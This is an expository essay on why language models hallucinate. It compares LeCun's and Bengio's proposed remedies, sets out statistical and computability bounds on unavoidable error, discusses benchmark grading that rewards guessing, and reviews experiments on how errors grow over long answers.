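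Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a flat Earth and a round one start out equally likely, and a society would publish the claim that the Earth is flat with probability 0.9 if it were flat and 0.6 if it were round, since people also form such groups for social reasons. The claim alone raises the probability of a flat Earth from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. Satellite measurements that are a million times more likely if the Earth is round then lower the odds of a flat Earth to 1.5 to a million. A thousand more posts from the society's members would barely change those odds, because the members would write them whatever the planet's shape. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even if many people said the Earth was flat, the system could find a better explanation, which is that they belong to a group with false beliefs.

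The Predictor should still be able to predict what flat-Earthers write. If a user asks, in the form of a communication act, whether a flat-Earth society's website calls the Earth flat, the Predictor should give a high probability. If the user enters "The Earth is flat" in factual syntax, the probability should be close to zero. Bengio objects that ordinary language models have no separate format for factual claims. A user can ask for a different persona, but the answer is still what some person would say.

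This example is easy because many measurements are relevant to it. The claim that people use only a tenth of their brains would be a harder test. If thousands of writers repeated it and the data contained few measurements against it, the shortest explanation of the records might well be that it is true. Tagging would help only if the system also had reason to think the writers were copying one another.

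### The claim that confident falsehoods become rare

Bengio and colleagues claim that confident falsehoods become extremely rare with enough computation. They define such a failure in terms of a small number ρ. When ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that the share of failures among users' questions falls to zero as training continues.

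The proof by Bengio and colleagues is only a few lines long and depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior. Wherever the Predictor fails, its output differs from the posterior by more than 0.05. If it converges, the share of questions with gaps this large shrinks toward zero, so the share with failures does too. Bengio and colleagues don't show that a real network would converge or how much computation it would need to do so.

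The proof also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. If the evidence supports a false claim at 97%, a Predictor that outputs 97% has made no error by this definition. The guarantee doesn't cover every question either. Bengio and colleagues concede that a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare ones, which matters because hallucination is worst on obscure subjects. But obscure questions might together make up a tenth of all use, in which case the failure rate couldn't approach zero unless the Predictor handled most of them well.

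Bengio's approach is promising but incomplete when applied to Adam Kalai's birthday. If the training records never give the date, the posterior for each day of the year should be roughly 1/365, or 0.3%, so a Predictor close to the posterior would not put 95% on 15 June. But 0.3% is close to zero, so a simple true-or-false reading would reject all 365 dates, including the right one. The surrounding software would have to compare the dates, find that none is much more probable than the rest, and reply that it doesn't know. This is an inference from the design, since Bengio and colleagues don't discuss such a case.

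### What Bengio and colleagues concede

The 2026 paper lists what a process for tagging text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues reply that the tagging can be conservative, treating anything doubtful as a communication act, and that developers can deal with occasional mistakes by checking the data and abstaining more often. Wiblin suggested using existing language models to label the text and pick out well-established facts, with some human oversight, and Bengio said this was the plan for an early version. The Predictor treats anything recorded as an observed fact as certain. If the labelling model invented a fact and recorded it in factual syntax, the new system would therefore take the hallucination as evidence.

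Factual syntax may also fail to mean the right thing in subjects where the Predictor's training data contains few or no verified facts. The Predictor might learn that "X is true" means something like "educated people would say X", in which case it would be imitating human assertions again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this won't happen and haven't proved it. They argue that the wrong meaning would fit the data badly, because a factual variable has to agree with measurements, paraphrases, translations and logical consequences. They also propose tests, such as asking about the same claim in both formats or checking whether rephrasing it changes the probability. The argument is more convincing for chemistry, where measurements constrain the answer, than for questions like what motivated a medieval king.

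The accuracy claims also hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Bengio and colleagues reply that this is standard in learning theory, and that a system can allow for its errors by using wider margins and abstaining. But that requires a rough estimate of how large the errors are, and the 2025 paper describes a kind of error that is difficult to detect. During training, the network learns how probable a theory is only by trying it. A theory it has never tried may get too little probability, and nothing guarantees that it will find every good one. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories, which would at least prevent it from overlooking what people already know. In the painter's case, if the Explainer never came up with the Geneva account, averaging would leave Lyon at 98%.

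Finally, the posterior itself can be wrong. The prior may be poor, the data may be too few, or the true explanation may lie outside the set of theories the system can express. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They call a Predictor honest if it reports what its prior and data support, regardless of the answer's effect, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken. In the 2025 paper, they say that more computation keeps improving the approximation, because the world model can generate as many practice examples as developers have the computing power to use. But more computation only brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, so it can't supply facts missing from the data, such as a birthday that nobody recorded.

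In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio was still describing experiments he wanted to run, including training small models from scratch. He also wants to fine-tune existing models with the new objective, which is cheaper and might make them more honest, but his mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch.

### LeCun's and Bengio's remedies compared

Bengio's and LeCun's remedies have more in common than their diagnoses. Both separate a model of the world from the process that uses it to answer questions, and both use latent variables to represent whatever the question leaves open. In 2023, Bengio and Hu suggested that the world model might be an energy-based model, the kind LeCun favours.

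LeCun wants a system to learn mostly from video and other sensory data, whereas Bengio would use the same raw text as today's models, along with scientific data, and change how developers present it to the network. Text is the better source for birthdays, citations and acronyms, and Bengio's tags would preserve who said what, which is useful when two documents disagree about a date.

LeCun and Bengio also differ over what the system should compute. LeCun's system computes an energy rather than a probability, which avoids a sum over every possible answer. Bengio's Predictor does output probabilities, but it avoids that sum by judging one statement at a time. A statement is either true or false, so if the Predictor gives it 30%, its negation gets 70%. Computing that probability exactly is still hard, because the calculation would have to include everything relevant that the question doesn't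 mention. For example, the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, also depends on sprinklers, snow and so on. Bengio proposes training a network in advance to approximate the result. If that works, users get a probability they can compare with a threshold, which an energy alone doesn't provide.

LeCun wants a new architecture, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his method doesn't depend on the architecture. Developers could keep transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and the usual methods of training them. Bengio and colleagues add that a good Predictor could in principle recover next-token predictions. For any opening of a text, one could ask it for the probability of the statement that the next token is "Paris". On this view, predicting tokens is one of many things a system might do with its knowledge, and it causes trouble when developers train the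 system to do nothing else.

This leaves open how Scientist AI would write a long answer, because the Predictor judges statements that something else has proposed. It could easily evaluate all 365 dates for a birthday, but there are too many possible biographies to list. One solution would be to have an ordinary language model draft the text and the Predictor check each claim. The draft would then come from the kind of generator that LeCun criticises, and avoiding hallucinations would depend on the checking.

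### What the diagnosis predicts

If imitation causes hallucination, errors should be most common where human text is sparse or wrong. Widespread misconceptions are a better test of this than sparse text, because LeCun also expects failures on rare questions. A model trained to imitate should repeat misconceptions confidently, even in a three-word answer, and more reliably as it gets better at matching its training text. The compounding-error argument gives no reason to expect this. If imitation is the cause, errors on equally difficult claims should also depend much less on how far into an answer the claims appear than on what people have written about the subject.

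If Bengio is right that current models represent the truth internally, researchers should be able to find signals of uncertainty inside a model that distinguish its correct answers from its invented ones better than its wording does. If no such signals exist, his account of today's models is wrong and better ways of asking won't help. He could still argue that training a model from scratch on tagged data would create such signals.

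If Bengio is right, hallucination should fall when developers change the training target but keep the architecture. The cleanest test would train two identical networks on the same raw text with the same amount of computation, one to predict tokens and the other to estimate which statements are true. If the second hallucinated just as much as the first, that would count heavily against his diagnosis. If a smaller change, such as rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty, reduced hallucination, that would also support his general idea.

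Any such test must count correct answers as well as errors, because a model can reduce its errors by answering less often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If new training made it abstain on half of them at random, it would get about 30 right and 20 wrong, and about 40% of its answers would still be false. If it had learned which of its answers were likely to be right, it might get 55 right and 10 wrong, and about 15% would be false. Bengio's diagnosis predicts a result like the second, with the same architecture.

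## Mathematical results on unavoidable error

LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, assumes an error rate e per token and gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct. Kalai and Vempala's theorem instead derives an error rate from how often facts occur in the training text, and the result does not depend on the length of the answer.

The theorem assumes almost ideal conditions for the model. The training text consists of n documents drawn independently from a world that never changes. Each document states at most one fact, every fact is true, and no misleading prompt steers the model towards nonsense. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. The paper's example is the statement that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a place called Salumeria. A reader who hasn't seen that statement can't tell whether she had the sandwich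 or a salad.

Calibration here applies to pieces of information rather than tokens, because people can word the same fact in many ways. A model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it generates with probability z appear, on average, in a fraction z of naturally occurring text.

### Facts seen exactly once

The theorem relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. The order of the sightings is arbitrary, so any of them is equally likely to have come last. The last sighting would have been of a new species only if that species appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 20 of the 100 sightings. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is therefore also about 20%.

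The same reasoning works for facts. If 20% of the facts in the training text occur exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in future text will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give a total probability of about 20% to statements that weren't in its training text. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, just as there are far more lunches that Alexa Wilkins didn't eat than lunches she did. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

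In the simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where m is the share of training facts that occur exactly once. For a million documents, an m of 20%, a miscalibration of 2% and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the minimum is 20% − 2% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 17.3%.

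The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The model may have memorised all the facts it saw once, and its errors concern the unseen ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once, even as the sample grows, so a corpus the size of the web can still leave many gaps. They also show that their minimum rate of hallucination can't be raised much in general. An algorithm that repeated training facts 80% of the time and made up unseen statements the other 20% would be almost calibrated, and would hallucinate at most 20% of the time.

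The theorem doesn't explain invented citations, because few references occur just once in the training data. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a reference usually appears on web pages, CVs and indexes as well as in other papers. The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic errors either, because a model can learn the rules. For both kinds of error, Kalai and Vempala suggest causes such as limited model capacity, and say that different architectures and learning algorithms might help. A made-up reference to a well-known article is therefore a defect in a particular model rather than a statistical necessity, and LeCun could be right to blame the architecture for it.

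Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show within the same framework that a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone won't prevent this. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the result applies to facts such as what someone ate for lunch, but not to arithmetic. A model asked about a lunch that isn't in its training data can avoid error only by declining to answer. The original theorem doesn't consider that option because it doesn't involve questions.

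### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues added questions and abstentions by comparing two tasks, writing a valid text and recognising one. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and again assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/w, where w is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem is

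err ≥ 2c − v/w − δ

Here, err is the probability that the model generates an error, c is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, and v is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration over texts as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. When the model answers questions, v becomes the largest number of valid answers to any one question, w becomes the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, and the probabilities are those of an answer given its question.

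The proof deals separately with errors that the classifier accepts and valid texts that it rejects. Half of the test is spread evenly over w errors, so each error makes up 1/(2w) of the test. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/w, so the error adds more than twice as much to err as to c.

Now suppose that 10% of the test consists of valid texts that the classifier rejects. Valid texts are half of the test, so 20% of the training text lies below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is then within δ of 20%. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most v/w of all the model's output, because there are only v valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/w. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

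Suppose users are equally likely to ask a model for the birthday of any of 1,000 people. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays perfectly. The other 200 were not in its training data, so for those people it assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The writers of the training text always give the right date.

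A probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date for the 200 people, including the correct ones. Correct dates make up half of the test and the classifier rejects a fifth of them, so c is 10%. The share above the threshold is 80% for both the model's output and the training text, so δ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 10% − 2/364 − 0, or 19.5%. Its actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

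From this result Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the earlier theorem that allows for questions and abstentions:

err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. The third term makes the formula weak for small datasets. If s is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate on birthdays is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

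More computing power wouldn't help with facts like these. Kalai and colleagues compare learning them to training an image classifier to label pet photos with the pets' birthdays. A classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs, but birthdays are essentially random, so there is no pattern to learn.

### What the bound implies about architecture

The proof does not depend on how the model computes its probabilities. It applies to a transformer, a system that composes whole answers at once, and a lookup table combined with a random number generator, because each produces texts with some set of probabilities.

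Next-token prediction doesn't matter either, since lowering the loss on tokens is the same as lowering it on whole documents. Kalai and Vempala discuss an idea close to LeCun's, that a model writing one token at a time may begin a sentence that has no true ending. They accept that transformers' computational limits may cause this, but deny that it is a statistical consequence of next-token training.

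The theorem gives a minimum error rate, but a poor architecture can add to it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of". It must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind", so if those are the only choices, it is wrong half of the time. A model that can use the whole sentence avoids this mistake, but it still lacks the information to give the 200 missing birthdays correctly.

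LeCun may therefore be right about some errors but wrong about these. The kind of system he wants would be subject to the same minimum error rate if training made its answers match the distribution of human text. If it instead picked the single best-scoring date, it would no longer be calibrated over texts, but the date would still be a guess.

### Calibration over texts and calibration about truth

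Kalai and colleagues conclude that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Bengio wants to train a system whose probabilities are as well calibrated as possible. They are talking about different kinds of calibration, so their positions do not directly conflict.

The table compares two systems answering questions about the 200 unknown birthdays. Both give every date the same probability and differ only in how they use that probability.

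| | System that samples a date | System that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives each date | 1/365 | 1/365 |
| What the user reads | A date, stated as fact | "I don't know" |
| Share of replies that are false | 99.7% | 0% |
| Calibrated over texts | Yes | No |
| Calibrated about truth | No | Yes |

The sampling system is calibrated over texts because it gives a date, as writers do when they mention a birthday. But it is far too confident as a source of information, since it is right only about 0.3% of the time. The abstaining system is calibrated about truth because its reply expresses no more confidence in any date than that date's 1/365 chance of being right.

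If the model in the worked example said "I don't know" about the 200 people, all of its output would lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text. δ would then be 20%, and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate would fall below zero, so the theorem would allow the model to make no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple model that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

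Pretraining discourages abstention, however. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9, on each unknown birthday. One that says "I don't know" 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates has a loss of 10.5. More generally, if δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, so training tends to shrink δ. Adding abstentions to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would learn to say "I don't know" where writers say it, which isn't always where the model lacks the answer.

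The two views are easy to reconcile for birthdays, because people seldom publish a wrong date. The probability a model assigns to a text can then also serve as the probability that the text is true, and the model only needs a rule for when to abstain. Popular misconceptions are harder. If 95% of writers repeat one, a base model gives it a probability of 95%, so a model that answers whenever its probability is above 75% would repeat it too. Here Bengio wants to go beyond an abstention rule and replace the 95% with a posterior probability that the claim is true.

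Calibration about truth isn't enough to prevent hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach a confidence of 0% to each answer, and have no calibration error. Some users ignore such warnings, so for many purposes the system should also withhold answers in which it has low confidence. Deciding when to withhold an answer can be easier than answering correctly. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can respond to a question in Māori by admitting this, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

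### Grading that rewards guessing

If base models hallucinate because of their training objective, post-training ought to be able to fix it. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why it couldn't eliminate hallucination. They argue that hallucination persists because developers select models by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing. This is a third diagnosis, separate from LeCun's and Bengio's.

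Under binary grading, a blind guess scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the other 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher. If each error subtracted one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

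The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. If the probability of being right is c, answering earns c − L(1 − c) points on average. This is positive only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). Calling that threshold t and solving for L gives

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2), and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 (0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2). A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. In binary grading, t and L are both zero. Terven and colleagues use the same scoring rule, with every score multiplied by 1 − t.

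Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized errors. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does well under one scoring system and badly under another. They also propose adding such rules to the tests that developers already care about, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others.

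"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks featured on popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

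Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM, one of the projects they drew on, has other tests that credit abstention. The survey shows only that developers have an incentive to reward guessing, not how much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives better evidence that scoring affects what developers would adopt. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer following the usual leaderboard would reject the method. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's average score from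 0.18 to 0.30. When the stated penalty was zero, the researchers used the second answer to choose a better guess instead of abstaining, and the score rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51. The other three models also improved under both rules.

### Objections to changing the scores

The same experiment reveals a weakness in the proposal. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

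Training on stated thresholds might improve this. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues tried it and reported that their method failed to produce distinct behaviour at different thresholds. The paper proposes a method intended to produce it.

Xing raises a commercial objection in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that a system that first works out whether it is sure enough to answer needs more computation than one that simply guesses. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of both systems, but the first would still cost more. This is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt the proposal, but it doesn't count against the diagnosis, since Xing also blames incentives and only adds that customers reward guessing too.

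Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use than a test that doesn't. They also admit that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude. A reply such as "sometime in autumn" is more useful than "I don't know" and less likely to be wrong than an exact date, but the scheme has no separate category for it. The scheme also doesn't distinguish minor errors, such as a wrong acronym, from dangerous ones, such as a wrong weight limit for a lift.

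### Proofs that every computable model errs somewhere

Other results concern what any computer program can do. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, and count a model as hallucinating if it fails to give that answer to even one question. They prove that for any list of models a program could write out, there is some way of assigning correct answers to questions under which every model on the list hallucinates, whatever its architecture or training.

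The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. In a table of answers, each row is a model and each column is a question. The proof defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the diagonal entry in that question's column. In this small example, the correct answer is always the diagonal entry plus one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
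|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **6** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down the list. The list may be infinite and can include every stage of every model's training. With a small change, each model makes infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that number (for question 3, models 1, 2 and 3), then each model is wrong on every question from its own number onwards.

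*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that sample their answers from a probability distribution. It also gives the everyday example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is a wrong answer. The paper counts a refusal as a failure too, but a refusal states nothing false, so it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense.

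The weakness of these proofs is that the mathematician picks the correct answers after seeing the models' outputs. Real facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, which DeepSeek got wrong, aren't chosen to make a model fail. Xu and colleagues do list some natural problems at which any model with limited time will fail, such as listing all of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings of 50 letters that use only two letters. But such problems have little in common with invented citations. Xu and colleagues also grant that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources such as a database.

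A model can make infinitely many errors that users very rarely encounter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) infers from a diagonal proof that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but that doesn't follow. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

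In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, some training method can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough correct training examples drawn from the same distribution. Their proof uses a simple method that memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough examples the training data will include nearly everything that users ask.

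This system would need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so nobody could build it, and Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest that anyone should. They argue that if a chatbot hallucinates often enough to matter, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm, because diagonalisation alone is compatible with an error rate close to zero. They compare this with data compression, where engineers routinely accept a scheme that fails on a very large set of inputs as long as those inputs almost never occur. Whether a rare error is acceptable still depends on the use.

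These results don't help decide between LeCun and Bengio. LeCun's search for a low-energy answer and Bengio's Predictor would run on computers, so the diagonal argument applies to them just as it does to ChatGPT. Either design, like a language model, could avoid the errors by abstaining.

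## Experiments on how errors grow with length

The theorems about unavoidable error hold for answers of any length. LeCun's formula predicts that errors become more likely as length grows, so researchers can test it by measuring how accuracy changes over a long answer or task.

### Texts that recover from an error

The formula treats every error as permanent. Miranda proposes comparing it with a model in which a text is either on track or derailed and can move between the two states at each token. Suppose a text on track derails with a probability of 0.1% per token, and a derailed text recovers with a probability of 5%. In the long run, derailments and recoveries must balance. If s is the share of texts on track, then

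0.001 × s = 0.05 × (1 − s)

which gives s = 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. If the chance of recovery is zero, this model turns into LeCun's and the share on track falls to zero. Even slow recovery makes a large difference. At 0.5% per token, the long-run share is 83%.

Recovery doesn't remove the errors already written. At 1,000 tokens, about 98% of texts are on track, but only 37% have never derailed. The average text of that length derails about once, for about 20 tokens. A mistake that the model later fixes does no harm in the working for a maths problem if the user needs only the last line. In a biography, the reader would see those 20 tokens of false text, which might name the wrong university. A correction would help only if the model wrote it out and the reader reached it.

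Miranda suggests measuring how often a system produces a fully correct proof or program at different lengths, then checking which error model fits the results better. The systems would include a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which rejects invalid steps so that the language model can go back and try again. If the recoverable model fits better, Miranda argues, the important difference is between language models with and without a verifier, not between language models and energy-based ones. Miranda made this proposal in May 2026 and provided no data. The experiments below test LeCun's assumptions that errors are permanent, independent and equally likely at every token, but none fits both error models to the same verifier-guided system.

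### Wrong first answers that snowball

An early experiment showed that one error can cause another. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, both long since superseded, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then explained their answer.

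GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9%. All the questions in each set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer would score very badly. In one case GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In new sessions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had used to support its wrong answers, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims because the claims were consistent with the first word of their answers, not because the models lacked knowledge.

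This contradicts the assumption of independence in a way that favours LeCun, since errors that cause more errors are worse than independent ones. But the errors started at the first token, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the limited computation a transformer can do before producing a single token. That is LeCun's argument about fixed computation, not his argument about length. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models wrote more before answering and did much better, with no errors on the senators, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. If every extra token only added risk, the models should have done worse. Recovery from errors was still rare. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, about 95% of its responses contained a snowballed falsehood.

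### Long tasks made of easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of five-letter words. At every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, 86% of runs would still have been error-free at that point. The formula was too optimistic because the models became less accurate from one turn to the next.

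To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely continuations will follow a record of mistakes with more mistakes. That explanation fits Bengio's diagnosis at least as well as LeCun's, because it attributes the errors to imitation.

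The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Starting their reasoning afresh each turn may also have helped, since removing the history helped the other models too. The models still generated text one token at a time, so doing so can't be enough to make errors spread.

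Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's failure rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps. At that rate, accuracy declines exponentially but slowly enough that very long answers can still be correct. Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, however, and the researchers say that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for reliability on long practical tasks.

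### Accuracy at different points in an answer

Most long answers to factual questions don't build each step on the one before, as a running total does. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and checked each factual claim against Wikipedia and Google results. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Their automatic checker agreed with human annotators on only 89% of claims, but they used it for answers of every length, so its mistakes probably don't explain the decline.

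A fall of four points is small for a reader who wants mostly accurate information, but much worse by LeCun's standard that one error spoils the whole answer. In one of the experiments, the biographies averaged about 60 claims after the first sentence, and 91% of those claims were correct. If the errors were independent, about 0.3% of biographies that long would have no errors after the first sentence.

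Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations for the decline. To see whether errors spread, they changed a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's birth date (from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943), and let GPT-4o continue. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the next sentence but rose slightly over the rest of the biography, from 90.8% to 91.2%. To see whether length alone lowers accuracy, they asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on early life that ranged from about 100 to 400 words. The career section was 92.5% accurate after the shortest opening and 92.3% after the longest. Because the career section had the same subject and length each time, this is close to a direct test of LeCun's claim that answers drift, and there was almost no drift.

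The results supported only the explanation that GPT-4o ran out of facts it could recall reliably as its answers got longer. When each 400-word answer covered one subject, either early life or career, 86.0% of its claims were correct. When each 400-word answer covered both subjects, 88.3% were correct. A longer answer on one subject has to include more obscure details, and those are more often wrong wherever they appear.

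A more recent study, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), found a much steeper decline. It tested eleven open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched off, and used Claude with web search to check their claims. On a set of general topics, the rate of unsupported claims rose by about 153% between the start and end of an answer from Qwen3-32B, compared with 14% for Qwen3-0.6B. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the larger model started with a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11% against 63%. Combining the figures gives rates of very roughly 28% and 72% at the end, so the larger model was still far more accurate even though it deteriorated more.

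Chakrabarti also found that errors come in runs. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. Neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure matter, which could produce such runs even if no error caused another. To test this, Chakrabarti intervened during text generation. Where a stronger model's predictions differed sharply from those of the tested model, the procedure reduced the probability of tokens with an unusual difference, while keeping the average difference the same. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The result suggests that token choice matters as well as missing knowledge. But some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's greater knowledge rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

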